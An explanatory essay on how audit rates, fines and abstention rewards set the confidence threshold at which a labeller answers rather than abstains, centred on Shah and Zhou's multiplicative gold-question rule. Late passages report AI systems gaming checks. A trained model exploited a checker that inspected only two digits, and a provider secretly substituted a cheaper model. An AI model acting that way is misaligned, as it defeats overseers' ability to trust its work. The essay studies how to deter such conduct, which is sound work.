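# Spot checks and random audits that make it pay to admit uncertainty

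## The problem: rewarding "I don't know" when few answers are checked

A spot check, or random audit, compares a randomly chosen part of someone's answers with the truth. People who buy or grade answers in bulk use spot checks because verifying everything would cost too much. Many of them would also prefer an answerer, whether a person or an AI system, to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. That is harder to arrange when few answers are checked, because most wrong guesses go unnoticed. Whether an answerer does better by admitting ignorance depends on how often checks happen and on the penalty for a wrong answer that a check finds.

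Suppose a worker labels 100 photographs for a company that trains image-recognition software. For each one she is asked "Is this the Golden Gate Bridge?", an example from Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2014), and can answer yes, no or "I'm not sure". The company (the "requester", on online labour platforms) already knows the correct answers for three of the photographs, but she can't tell which three. In 60 photographs she can see at once whether the bridge is there. The other 40 show something in fog, and for each of these she leans towards one answer but gives it only a 60% chance of being right.

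An abstention is a decision not to answer, which here means choosing "I'm not sure". Her confidence, p, is the probability she assigns to her answer being correct, which is close to 1 for the clear photographs and 0.6 for the foggy ones. The ground truth is the correct answer or a trusted substitute, such as an expert's judgment. The audit rate, q, is the probability that the requester checks a given answer against the ground truth. With three known answers among 100 photographs, q is 0.03.

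The requester wants a worker to label an item when the worker's confidence is above some threshold, t, and to abstain when it is below. Shah and Zhou write that the choice of t may depend on several factors, including the budget, the label quality the requester wants and the method for combining labels from several workers. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if the worker maximizes her expected pay by answering above t and abstaining below it.

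The usual way of paying for such work fails this test. Shah and Zhou observe that requesters typically pay in proportion to the amount of work done, so workers answer questions they are unsure about. At one cent per label, our worker earns a dollar if she labels everything and 60 cents if she abstains on the 40 foggy photographs, so she labels everything. On average, 24 of her foggy labels are right and 16 are wrong, and the requester can't tell which are which. The three known answers are little help, because if 16 of the 100 labels are wrong, the chance that all three known photographs are labeled correctly is 84/100 × 83/99 × 82/98, or about 59%.

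### The fully checked baseline

Suppose for the moment that the requester could check all 100 labels. A correct label earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong label loses F points, the fine. A worker with confidence p who answers can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × F

points. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than F/(1 + F). The fine thus fixes the threshold. A requester who starts from a threshold and wants the matching fine solves t = F/(1 + F) for F and gets

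F = t/(1 − t).

The table gives the fines for three thresholds, with the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Fine F | Score at p = 0.6 | Score at p = 0.8 | Score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The worker labels the foggy photographs when the fine is 1, since each earns her 0.2 points on average, but abstains on them when the fine is 3. With the higher fine, the requester gets 60 correct labels and 40 gaps instead of about 84 correct labels and 16 wrong ones. Losing 24 correct labels to avoid 16 wrong ones helps him only if a wrong label does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good.

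That ratio of 1.5 is the odds that a foggy label is right, 0.6 to 0.4, and the formula t/(1 − t) gives the odds at the threshold. A requester who knows how many correct labels make up for one wrong one can therefore set the fine at that number. The fine rises steeply as the threshold nears 1, from 9 at a threshold of 0.9 to 99 at a threshold of 0.99.

The calculation assumes that the worker wants the highest expected score, but she has to rely on her own estimate of her accuracy, which may be wrong. Suppose she thinks she is right about the foggy photographs 80% of the time when the true figure is 60%. With a fine of 3, she expects to gain 0.2 points per label, so she answers and loses an average of 0.6. The rule makes her act honestly on her beliefs, but she still hands in too many wrong labels because she is overconfident.

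Fines are also hard to use in practice because, as Shah and Zhou point out, crowdsourcing platforms let requesters pay workers but not penalise them. However, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable reward for abstaining is equivalent to a fine. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from all three scores and dividing by 0.25 gives back 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer. The incentives are the same, but the total payment differs, since a worker who abstains on all 100 photographs now collects 75 points.

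The threshold rule comes from engineering. C. K. Chow worked it out for pattern-recognition machines in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections, which built on his earlier work on reading characters. Such a machine may "reject" an input it cannot classify with enough certainty. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated Chow's rule, which is to reject an input whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Raising the threshold leads to more rejections and fewer errors. Research on such machines has continued under the name "machine learning with a reject option", and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman.

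Engineers usually write Chow's rule in terms of costs. An error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs c, which is less than one half. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best policy, which is to answer only when confidence exceeds 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the machine should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.8, whether that confidence is 0.88 or 0.96. This is the same rule as before, with c equal to 1/(1 + F), so a rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a fine of 4. An engineer can set a machine's threshold directly, but the requester cannot set the worker's, so he has to choose a payment that leads her to adopt his threshold.

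Most tests don't do this. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the fine is zero and so is the threshold. A guess then earns p on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing can never do worse on average, as Moon (2026) points out about the grading of language models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Guessing does better whenever there is any chance of being right. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 40 foggy photographs would expect 20 points from them, but would get none if she admitted that she couldn't tell. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame this kind of grading for the confident falsehoods that language models produce.

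### Reporting a probability instead

A worker's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether her confidence is above or below the threshold. The requester could instead ask her for the probability that her answer is right and pay her by a proper scoring rule, under which no report has a better expected score than her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest report is the only best one. A standard example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a foggy photograph, the worker's expected penalty is 0.24 if she reports her true 0.6, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.40 if she claims to be certain. General theory for such rules goes back at least to a characterisation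 that McCarthy published in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). These rules are closely related to the fines above. A 1989 theorem of Schervish, set out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), represents practically every proper scoring rule as a weighted mixture of scores that each have a single threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) proves in a few lines of integration that the Brier score is the mixture that weights all thresholds equally.

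### Gold questions and review afterwards

All of this assumes that the requester can compare every answer with the truth. If he can check only a few, he has two ways to do it.

The requester can mix in unmarked gold questions, which are questions whose answers he already knows. The three known photographs are gold questions. In the scheme that Shah and Zhou analyse, the requester places them at random in the task, waits until the worker has submitted everything, and then bases her pay on the gold questions alone. The worker knows that the task contains gold questions but not which ones they are, so to her every photograph has the same 3% chance of being one, whatever she answers.

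The requester can instead review the labels afterwards. He plants no gold questions, waits for the labels to come back, draws three at random and has an expert find the correct answers to those three. This suits questions nobody has the answers to yet, and he learns something new from every label he pays for, whereas he learns only about the worker from a label on a gold question. But he has to pay the expert again for each new batch, while he pays for a gold question once and can use it for many workers, at least until they start to recognise it.

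The two methods also treat abstentions differently. Suppose the worker abstains on all 40 foggy photographs. Some of the gold questions will probably be among them, and on average only 1.8 of the three will test a label she gave. A reviewer who works afterwards can skip the abstentions and draw all three checks from the 60 labels she gave, which raises the audit rate on those labels from 3% to 5%. Her chance of facing a check then depends on what she reported, and she may consider this when deciding whether to answer.

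### How often to check, and what to charge

Under either method, the fines in the table can fail badly once most labels go unchecked. The reason is unchecked pay, meaning what an answer earns when nobody checks it. Suppose that the requester, having no grounds to withhold payment, gives 1 point for each unchecked label and nothing for an abstention, and applies the fine of 3 to any wrong label that a check turns up. At an audit rate of 3%, a foggy label is worth

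0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 3) = 0.952

points to the worker on average. With every label checked, the same fine made the same label worth −0.6, and she abstained. Now she labels all 40. She would even profit from a label she was certain was wrong, which would still bring in 0.97 − 0.03 × 3, or 0.88 points.

So the requester has to decide how often to check and how much to fine the worker when a check finds a wrong answer. He can make up for rare checks with a larger fine, or for a small fine with more checks, but he can't raise either indefinitely. Each extra check requires someone to find the correct answer for one more photograph. Where a platform forbids penalties, the most he can take from the worker is what the task would otherwise have paid her. Shah and Zhou's scheme goes to that limit. For a threshold of one half, it doubles her reward for every gold question she gets right and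 cuts it to zero if she answers any of them wrong.

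## Theory: how the audit rate and the fine together set the threshold

A fine of 3 failed at an audit rate of 3% because the requester paid a full point for every label he didn't check. To find out what would have worked, consider a single photograph. Write u for unchecked pay and a for what the worker earns by abstaining, which is the same whether or not the requester looks at that photograph. If she answers, the requester checks her label with probability q, and she then earns 1 point if it is right and loses F if it is wrong. With probability 1 − q he doesn't check, and she earns u. A worker who wants the highest average pay answers when

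q[p − (1 − p)F] + (1 − q)u > a.

Solving for the confidence at which the two sides are equal gives her threshold:

t = [F + (a − (1 − q)u)/q] / (1 + F).

If every label is checked and abstaining pays nothing, the formula reduces to the baseline's F/(1 + F). It assumes that answering takes no effort, that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what she reports, and that she cares only about her average pay.

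The product q(1 + F) matters as much as the threshold. It is the audit rate times the difference in pay between a right and a wrong label when the requester checks. If it is 4, a 0.1 increase in a worker's confidence raises her average pay from answering by 0.4 points. If it is 0.04, the same increase adds only 0.004 points, so she has very little reason to care about the threshold, even if it is right.

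### Full pay for unchecked answers

A requester who has no grounds to reject a label usually pays for it, so take u = 1 and a = 0. The worker's average pay from answering is then 1 − q(1 − p)(1 + F). She can count on the point unless her label is both wrong and checked, in which case she loses the point and pays the fine as well. She answers as long as this expected loss is less than 1 point. The requester gets the threshold he wants if

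q(1 + F) = 1/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the right-hand side is 4, so the fine has to be 3 if he checks every label and 39 if he checks one in ten.

| Audit rate q | Fine for t = 0.5 | Fine for t = 0.75 | Fine for t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 39 | 99 |
| 0.03 | 66 | 132 | 332 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 199 | 499 |

If the requester keeps the fine at 3 but checks only one label in ten, the threshold is −1.5. No confidence is that low, so the worker answers everything, even when she knows her label is wrong. The same happens whenever q(1 + F) is below 1, which with a fine of 3 means an audit rate under 25%. Above that rate, the fine starts to deter low-confidence answers, but only gradually. At 50% the threshold is 0.5, so the worker still labels her foggy photographs, where her confidence is 0.6. She stops labeling them once the audit rate passes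 62.5%.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition of the same form for a language model that writes answers while a second model audits them. The paper's "deterrence margin" is the audit probability times the difference between the rewards for a good and a bad verdict, minus what the first model gains by misbehaving. For a worker who knows her label is wrong, the difference is 1 + F and the gain is the 1 point she would get for an unchecked label, so the margin is positive when q(1 + F) is above 1.

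### Equal pay for unchecked answers and abstentions

Now suppose the requester pays nothing for abstentions or unchecked labels. The worker's choice then affects her pay only if he checks the photograph, so the audit rate doesn't change which choice is better for her. She answers when p − (1 − p)F is positive, so a fine of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75 whether the requester checks every label or one in a million. Shah and Zhou's scheme has this property because it bases the worker's pay on the gold questions alone.

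The rule also works without a fine. If unchecked labels and abstentions both earn c points, the threshold is (F + c)/(1 + F). With no fine and c = 0.75, the threshold is again 0.75. The requester then pays 0.75 for every abstention and every unchecked label, 1 for a label that passes a check, and 0 for one that fails.

However, when audits are rare, little is at stake in each answer. At an audit rate of 3% and a fine of 3, with no points for abstaining, answering loses the worker an average of 0.018 points on a foggy photograph and earns her 0.024 points on one where she is 95% sure. Even a label she is certain of earns an average of only 0.03 points, so if that isn't worth the effort of typing it in, she does better to abstain on everything. The audit rate has no effect on the threshold only when the answerer is neutral towards risk and answering takes no effort.

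The requester can restore the original incentives by dividing the reward and penalty for checked labels by the audit rate, q. At a 3% rate, a correct label would earn 33 points when checked and a wrong one would lose 100. The worker's average pay would be the same as if every label were checked, but nearly all of her labels would earn nothing and her pay would depend on the few that are checked.

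### Full pay and no fines

On a platform that forbids fines, F is 0. If the requester also pays in full for unchecked labels, answering earns qp + (1 − q) on average, and he has to pay enough for an abstention to match this at the threshold:

a = 1 − q(1 − t).

When every label is checked and the threshold is 0.75, an abstention earns 0.75, as it did in the fully checked baseline. Moon stated this rule in one version of the instructions given to language models. At an audit rate of 10%, an abstention must earn 0.975, because a guess is nearly certain to be paid.

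At that price, the requester pays almost the same amount for very different work. A worker who abstains on all 100 photographs earns 97.5 points. One who labels the 60 clear photographs and abstains on the other 40 earns 99, and one who labels the 60 and guesses on the other 40 earns 98.4 on average. Abstaining only on the unclear photographs is still the best policy, but it earns just 0.6 points more than guessing on them.

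The next table compares the three payment rules at an audit rate of 10% and a threshold of 0.75. It shows how much the worker gains on average by answering instead of abstaining.

| Payment rule | Fine | Pay for abstaining | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay for unchecked labels | 39 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| No pay for unchecked labels | 3 | 0 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
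| Full pay for unchecked labels, no fines | 0 | 0.975 | −0.015 | +0.005 | +0.02 |

All three rules have the same threshold, but the gains and losses under the rule without fines are a fortieth of those under the rule with a fine of 39. The amounts she can lose from a failed check, 1 point and 40 points, are in the same ratio. For a given audit rate, the requester can make honesty worth more to her only by putting more points at stake in each check.

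### Fewer checks and larger fines

When unchecked labels earn full pay, the threshold depends only on q(1 + F), where q is the audit rate and F is the fine. A requester can therefore halve q and double 1 + F without changing the worker's average pay at any level of confidence. Each time he does this, he halves the cost of checking.

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) adds up what society loses through crime: the damage from the offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. A fine costs society roughly nothing, since somebody else receives what the offender pays. If offenders respond only to the expected fine (the probability of conviction times the size of the fine), then lowering the probability and raising the fine in proportion leaves the number of offences unchanged and reduces spending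 on police and courts. Society's loss is therefore smallest when the probability is as close to zero as possible and the fine is large enough to compensate. Becker saw a similar tendency in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which caught few criminals and punished them severely.

People with experience of the courts generally thought that certainty of punishment deterred more than severity, and Becker cites early statistical work on seven felonies that mostly supported this view. He explained it by supposing that offenders like risk. People who like risk are deterred less by a small chance of a huge fine than by a large chance of a small one, even when both cost the same on average, so very rare enforcement is no longer ideal against them. Becker thought the case for rare checks was even stronger for people who dislike risk, because a rare large fine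 deters them more than a frequent small one.

Economists who study contracts came to random checks while working on a different problem. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a person whose income varies and is visible only to him. An investor or insurer can check it, but only at a cost. If checks cannot be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower makes a fixed payment when the project does well, and the lender checks only when the borrower says it has done badly.

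Townsend then shows that random checks can do better. Suppose a project returns either 100 or 20, and the borrower has agreed to pay the lender 40 in the good case and 10 in the bad one. If the project returns 100, he keeps 60 by reporting it honestly. If he reports a bad result instead, he keeps 90 if the lender doesn't check and nothing if the lender does. A certain check would therefore make lying 60 worse than honesty, which is more deterrence than the lender needs. If the lender checks reports of a bad result with probability q, a borrower who cares only about his expected payoff stays honest as long as (1 − q) × 90 is no more than 60, so checking one in three of these reports is enough.

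Townsend also considers the limiting case in which ending up with nothing is infinitely bad for the borrower. The lender can then make the probability of a check as close to zero as he likes and come arbitrarily close to what he could achieve if checking were free. Townsend adds in a footnote that the lender can't fully achieve that result, because nothing discourages lying when the probability is exactly zero.

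*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for contracts with AI providers. It considers an organisation that buys text or code from a provider who may secretly use a cheaper model than the organisation wants. The organisation first sees a rough signal of quality, such as the length of the output, and can then pay for a proper inspection. The contract sets the payments with and without an inspection, and commits the organisation to inspecting with certain probabilities.

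The proof rescales the payments. Suppose the customer inspects 10% of jobs, at a cost of $1 per inspection, and pays $1.10 for an uninspected job, $2 for one that passes and nothing for one that fails. He then inspects only 1% of jobs, cuts the payment for uninspected ones to $1.00 and raises the payment for a pass to $20. Under both contracts, the provider earns an average of 99 cents a job from the payment for uninspected work, plus 20 cents if the job would pass an inspection. Its average pay is therefore the same as before whichever model it uses, so its best choice of model is also the same. The customer's average spending on inspections falls from 10 cents a job to 1 cent. He can always repeat this step, so no contract with paid inspections is optimal. His total cost can approach what it would be if inspections were free, but an optimum exists only if he can reach that level without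 paying for any inspections.

Payments in this model cannot be negative, so the amount that grows without limit is a bonus. A platform therefore can't prevent the exchange by banning fines if it still allows unlimited bonuses. Saig and colleagues call such contracts impractical and note that Mirrlees had derived a similar result for contracts without a second inspection.

### Caps and commitment

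Nobody fines a photo labeler a million points, and the simplest reason is that she doesn't have them. If F cannot exceed some maximum and unchecked labels earn full pay, the audit rate has to be at least

1/[(1 − t)(1 + maximum fine)].

Suppose she can lose at most the task's full 100 points for a single failed check, including the point for the label itself. Then 1 + F is at most 100, and the requester has to check at least 2% of the labels for a threshold of 0.5, 4% for 0.75 and 10% for 0.9. He has only three known answers among his 100 photographs, so he can check 3%, just short of the rate for 0.75.

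A cap also restores an optimal contract in the model of Saig and colleagues. They consider a rule that an inspected job never earns more than it would have uninspected, which they think is natural for software because inspection tends to find faults. Since payments can't be negative either, a provider that fails an inspection loses at most the price of an uninspected job. The customer therefore can't keep making inspections rarer and compensating with larger payments. Random inspection can still be cheaper than inspecting by a fixed rule. Dye, in a 1986 paper that they cite, had avoided the problem by assuming bounded payments and risk aversion.

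Saig and colleagues show that an optimum also exists if the requester can't commit to an inspection rate q. The worker can't observe q and knows only that the requester says he will check, for example, 3% of her labels. If checking costs more than it brings in, he will be tempted to skip it once she has handed them in. His promise to check at random is believable only if he is indifferent between checking and not checking.

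In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, when the auditor cannot commit to an audit rate, a larger fine reduces the number of checks but not the share of bad answers. Suppose an auditor gains 10 for each bad answer she catches and loses 1 for each check, with no further penalty for checking a good answer. She is indifferent between checking and not checking when one answer in ten is bad. The answerer, who gains 1 by misbehaving, is indifferent when the audit rate times the reward gap equals 1. The two are in balance at an audit rate of 25% with a gap of 4, and at 2.5% with a gap of 40. The share of bad answers is 10% in both cases because it depends only on the auditor's own rewards. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two sides do not in general settle into this balance, and they argue for rewards that change during training for this reason.

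A requester who plants gold questions largely avoids the difficulty, because he decides how many to include before the worker starts, and marking them afterwards takes almost no effort.

### Risk aversion and the variance of pay

Rare large fines also make pay more erratic. If the requester adjusts the fine so that the threshold stays at 0.75, a photograph on which the worker is 95% sure earns her 0.8 points on average at any audit rate. The variance of her pay for it is

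(1 − p)/[q(1 − t)²] − [(1 − p)/(1 − t)]²,

and when q is small the first term dominates, so the variance grows roughly like 1/q. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.87 points when the requester checks everything and 2.8 points when he checks one label in ten.

This matters to a worker who dislikes risk. Suppose she has savings worth 100 points and values money by its logarithm, a standard assumption that makes losing half her money as bad for her as doubling it would be good. She answers when doing so raises the average logarithm of her money, and her threshold differs from the 0.75 the requester intended.

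| Audit rate | Fine | Standard deviation of pay at p = 0.95 | Her actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.754 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 79 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 4.5 | 0.95 |

With full checking, the fine is small compared with a worker's savings, and her risk aversion hardly matters. At an audit rate of 4%, one fine would take almost everything she has, so she abstains on photographs she would get right nine times out of ten. The requester could lower the fine to correct for this, but he would need to know how risk-averse she is and how much money she has, and both differ between workers.

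Becker's conclusion about people who dislike risk doesn't carry over. He welcomes the extra deterrence because the offences do more harm than good, but a requester who deters his workers too much loses correct labels he wanted. Becker's measure of society's loss also leaves out the burden of living with the risk of a large fine. That omission would matter little in Townsend's model, where the borrower knows his own income and an honest one is never punished, however severe the penalty for lying. But an honest worker can be fined. When she labels photographs with 95% confidence, one label in twenty is wrong, and the requester will sometimes check one of those. If she dislikes risk, he has to pay her more to keep her, which reduces what he saves on checks.

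Variance can be a problem even for someone who doesn't mind risk, if she learns the rule from her own pay. At an audit rate of 2% and a fine of 199, a guess on a foggy photograph loses her 0.6 points on average. But a guess is both wrong and checked only 0.8% of the time. If she guesses on all 40, she has about a 73% chance of avoiding any fine, and she would probably conclude that guessing is worthwhile. A language model trained by reward also learns from experience. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) held the expected fine fixed and found that rare large fines produced extreme training signals and barely beat no audits.

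### When the checker makes mistakes

The requester's checks may themselves be unreliable. An expert can misjudge a photograph taken in fog, and a program that compares answers can reject a correct one because of its wording. Suppose a wrong label passes a check with probability e and a correct label fails with probability d. A label then passes with probability

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e.

The worker's pay depends on whether her label passes, so she compares this probability, instead of p, with the threshold t that the requester meant to set. As long as correct labels pass more often than wrong ones, she answers when

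p > (t − e)/(1 − d − e).

This is easiest to see when unchecked labels and abstentions earn the same. The formula also holds for the other two payment rules, because under all three a check affects her pay only through its verdict.

Suppose a checker passes 30% of wrong labels and never rejects a correct one. If the intended threshold is 0.75, the worker's actual threshold is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. She still abstains on her foggy photographs but now labels those on which she is 70% sure. To restore the 0.75 threshold, the requester calculates how often a label given with 75% confidence would pass, which is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 82.5% of the time. He then sets the fine at 0.825/0.175, or about 4.7, instead of 3. If he checks 10% of labels and pays in full for the rest, the same correction raises the fine from 39 to 56 or, on a platform without fines, raises the pay for an abstention from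 0.975 to 0.9825.

Rejecting correct labels raises the threshold instead. If the checker wrongly fails 10% of correct labels and catches every wrong one, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.83. At 25% it reaches 1, and above that even a worker who is certain of her label does better to abstain. If the checker never passes a wrong label, a worker who is certain gains by answering only when d, the share of correct labels rejected, is below 1 − t. A requester who wants a threshold of 0.99 therefore needs a checker who wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of correct labels. He can tolerate many more wrong labels getting through. At a threshold of 0.75, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when e is three times d, for example when the checker passes 15% of wrong labels and rejects 5% of correct ones, although the worker then has less to gain from being right.

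Checking errors weaken her incentive by the factor 1 − d − e. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a noisy judge weakens deterrence by the same factor, which is the rate at which it rejects bad answers minus the rate at which it rejects good ones. Wrongful rejections also take up the checkers' time if someone has to recheck the label. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study regulators who use AI to flag violations and people to review them. When reviewers are short of time, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

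To correct the fine, the requester has to know the checker's error rates. If he believes that 30% of wrong labels get through when the true figure is 10%, his fine of 4.7 puts the threshold at 0.81. He could instead have two experts check each audited label and accept it only if both approve. If their mistakes were independent and neither ever rejected a correct label, 9% of wrong labels would get through, and the original fine of 3 would give a threshold of about 0.73. But each check would cost twice as much, and two experts looking at the same fog may well make the same mistake.

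The error rate may also change once the answerer learns what the checker overlooks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to rewrite a sequence of digits, but the automatic checker that determined its reward checked only the last two. After the model was trained, the checker accepted 99.4% of its outputs on test problems, but only 2.2% of them were correct.

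## Theory: paying for a batch of answers through hidden known questions

The payment rules so far pay for each photograph separately and add up the payments. A requester who hides gold questions in a batch can also pay once for the whole batch, so that what the worker earns on one gold question depends on how she did on the others. Shah and Zhou asked which rules of this kind make a worker abstain exactly when her confidence is below the threshold. Many do, but only one pays the minimum to every worker whose checked answers are all wrong.

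### The model and the rule

A batch contains N questions, each with one correct answer. G of them, placed at random, are gold, so the audit rate q is G/N. The requester marks each gold question as right, wrong or abstained, and the worker's pay depends only on those G marks. Pay ranges from a minimum, which is zero on a platform that forbids fines, to a maximum, which goes to a worker who gets every gold question right. Shah and Zhou assume that the worker knows her confidence in each answer, that her chances of being right are independent across questions, and that she wants the highest expected pay.

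With a minimum of zero, their rule starts her reward at the top pay times t^G. The requester then goes through the gold questions and multiplies the reward by

- 1/t for each right answer,
- 1 for each abstention,
- 0 for each wrong answer.

If C gold answers are right and none is wrong, she therefore receives the top pay times t^(G−C). Shah and Zhou also state the rule in this compact form. If the requester guarantees a minimum above zero, he applies the rule to the difference between the top pay and the minimum, then adds the minimum.

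In their example the threshold is 1/2, there are three gold questions and the top pay is 80 cents. The reward starts at 80 × 1/8, or 10 cents, and doubles with each right answer, to 20, 40 and 80 cents. One wrong answer reduces it to zero, even if the other two are right.

Each gold question she answers therefore puts her whole reward at risk. At a threshold of 1/2, she can gain as much as she can lose. At 0.75, a right answer adds only a third to the reward, so she risks three times what she can gain. In general, for a threshold t, the ratio of loss to gain is t/(1 − t), the same as the fine F in the fully checked baseline.

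When Shah and Zhou tried the rule on photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, they raised the reward by half for each right answer, which sets the threshold at 2/3. A threshold of 1/2 would have had no effect, because a worker's preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is always at least 50% likely to be right.

### Why the worker follows the threshold

Suppose first that every question is gold. A worker who answers some of the questions is paid only if all those answers are right. The probability of that is the product of her confidences, and each right answer multiplies the reward by 1/t. Her expected pay is therefore the starting reward times

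(p₁/t) × (p₂/t) × (p₃/t) × …

with one factor for each question she answers. A factor is above 1 when her confidence exceeds t and below 1 when it doesn't. She gets the largest product by answering every question with p above t and abstaining on the rest. Choosing a less likely answer would only shrink its factor.

Now suppose that only G of the N questions are gold and she can't tell which. For any set of G questions that might be the gold ones, her expected pay is the starting reward times the factors for the questions she answers in that set. The same policy is best for every possible set, so it is also best on average over all of them. The threshold is therefore t, however small the audit rate G/N is.

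The argument works only if her chances of being right on different questions are independent. Suppose all 100 photographs show the same unfamiliar bridge and she is asked to name it. Her best guess has a 40% chance of being right, and it is either right for every photograph or wrong for every photograph. Under the 80-cent rule, giving that name 100 times earns 80 cents with probability 0.4, or 32 cents on average, while abstaining throughout earns 10 cents. So she answers even though her confidence is below the threshold of 0.5, and she would do so at any confidence above 1/8. A rule that adds up separate payments doesn't have this weakness, because the average total is the same whether or not her mistakes are correlated.

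### Why it is the only rule of its kind

The proof that no other rule will do starts from a condition that every incentive-compatible rule has to meet. Take any one gold question and fix the marks on all the others. Then

t × (pay if right) + (1 − t) × (pay if wrong) = pay if she abstains.

In the 80-cent example, suppose she answered one gold question correctly and abstained on another. On the third, a right answer brings her pay to 40 cents, a wrong one to 0 and an abstention to 20, so abstaining pays half as much as a right answer.

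The condition is easy to understand with only one question. The worker must prefer to answer when her confidence is just above the threshold and to abstain when it is just below, so at the threshold the two choices must pay the same. With more questions, this reasoning shows only that the two sides of the condition are equal on average over her other answers, some of which may be wrong. But this equality must hold whatever her confidence in those other answers. The difference between the two sides is a polynomial in those confidences, and if a polynomial is zero over a whole range of values, all its coefficients are zero. Shah and Zhou use this to show that the equality holds for each combination of marks separately. When some questions aren't gold, they extend the result step by step, starting from the case in which she abstains on all the other gold questions.

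They then add one requirement, which they call "no free lunch": a worker who answers at least one gold question and gets all her gold answers wrong is paid the minimum. Here is the proof for three gold questions, with the minimum set to zero and R, W and A standing for right, wrong and abstained.

1. The requirement says that W, A, A pays nothing.
2. Apply the condition to the second question. The pay for W, R, A times t, plus the pay for W, W, A times 1 − t, must equal the pay for W, A, A, which is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both of them are zero as well.
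3. Apply it to the third question in the same way. W, R, R and W, R, W also pay nothing. The order of the questions doesn't matter, so any wrong answer brings the pay to zero.
4. With the pay for a wrong answer at zero, the condition says that t times the pay for a right answer equals the pay for an abstention. Each right answer therefore multiplies the pay by 1/t.
5. Three right answers must earn the top pay, so three abstentions earn the top pay times t³.

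Shah and Zhou call the requirement mild because someone who guesses at random on several two-option questions will rarely get them all wrong. But it means that a worker with nine gold answers right and one wrong receives the same payment as a worker with ten wrong. A requester who finds this too harsh can choose another incentive-compatible rule, but must then sometimes pay extra to a worker whose checked answers were all wrong.

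### Multiplying compared with adding

The obvious alternative is to add up separate payments for the gold questions. The requester divides the top pay by G and gives that amount for each right gold answer, t times that amount for each abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. With a top pay of 80 cents, three gold questions and a threshold of 1/2, a right answer earns 26.7 cents and an abstention earns 13.3 cents. This additive rule is also incentive-compatible, but it fails the no-free-lunch requirement because a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the other two still earns 26.7 cents.

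The two rules differ most in what they pay people who contribute nothing. Someone who answers two-option questions at random earns 40 cents on average under the additive rule. Under the multiplicative rule, they earn 80 cents only if they get all three gold questions right, a one-in-eight chance, so they average 10 cents. A worker who abstains on every question also gets 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 under the multiplicative rule. With ten gold questions instead of three, both workers would still average 40 cents under the additive rule, but less than a tenth of a cent under the multiplicative rule.

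No incentive-compatible rule with the same top pay can pay less to workers who abstain on everything or guess at random. Since a wrong answer can't earn less than zero, the condition above implies that an abstention always pays at least t times as much as a right answer. If we replace three right answers with abstentions one by one, the pay after each step is at least t times what it was before, so a worker who abstains on everything must get at least t³ of the top pay, or 10 cents. A random guesser gets all three right one time in eight and must then receive the full 80 cents, so his expected pay is also at least 10 cents. Shah and Zhou prove the same for workers who abstain on some gold questions and guess on the rest.

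The next table applies both rules to the batch of 60 clear and 40 foggy photographs. The worker is certain of the clear ones and 60% confident about the foggy ones. The threshold is 0.75, the top pay is 80 cents, and three of the 100 photographs are gold.

| What the worker does | Average pay, additive (cents) | Average pay, multiplicative (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the clear photographs, abstains on the foggy ones | 72.0 | 58.3 |
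| Labels the clear photographs, guesses on the foggy ones | 67.2 | 47.3 |
| Abstains on everything | 60.0 | 33.8 |
| Picks every answer at random | 40.0 | 10.0 |

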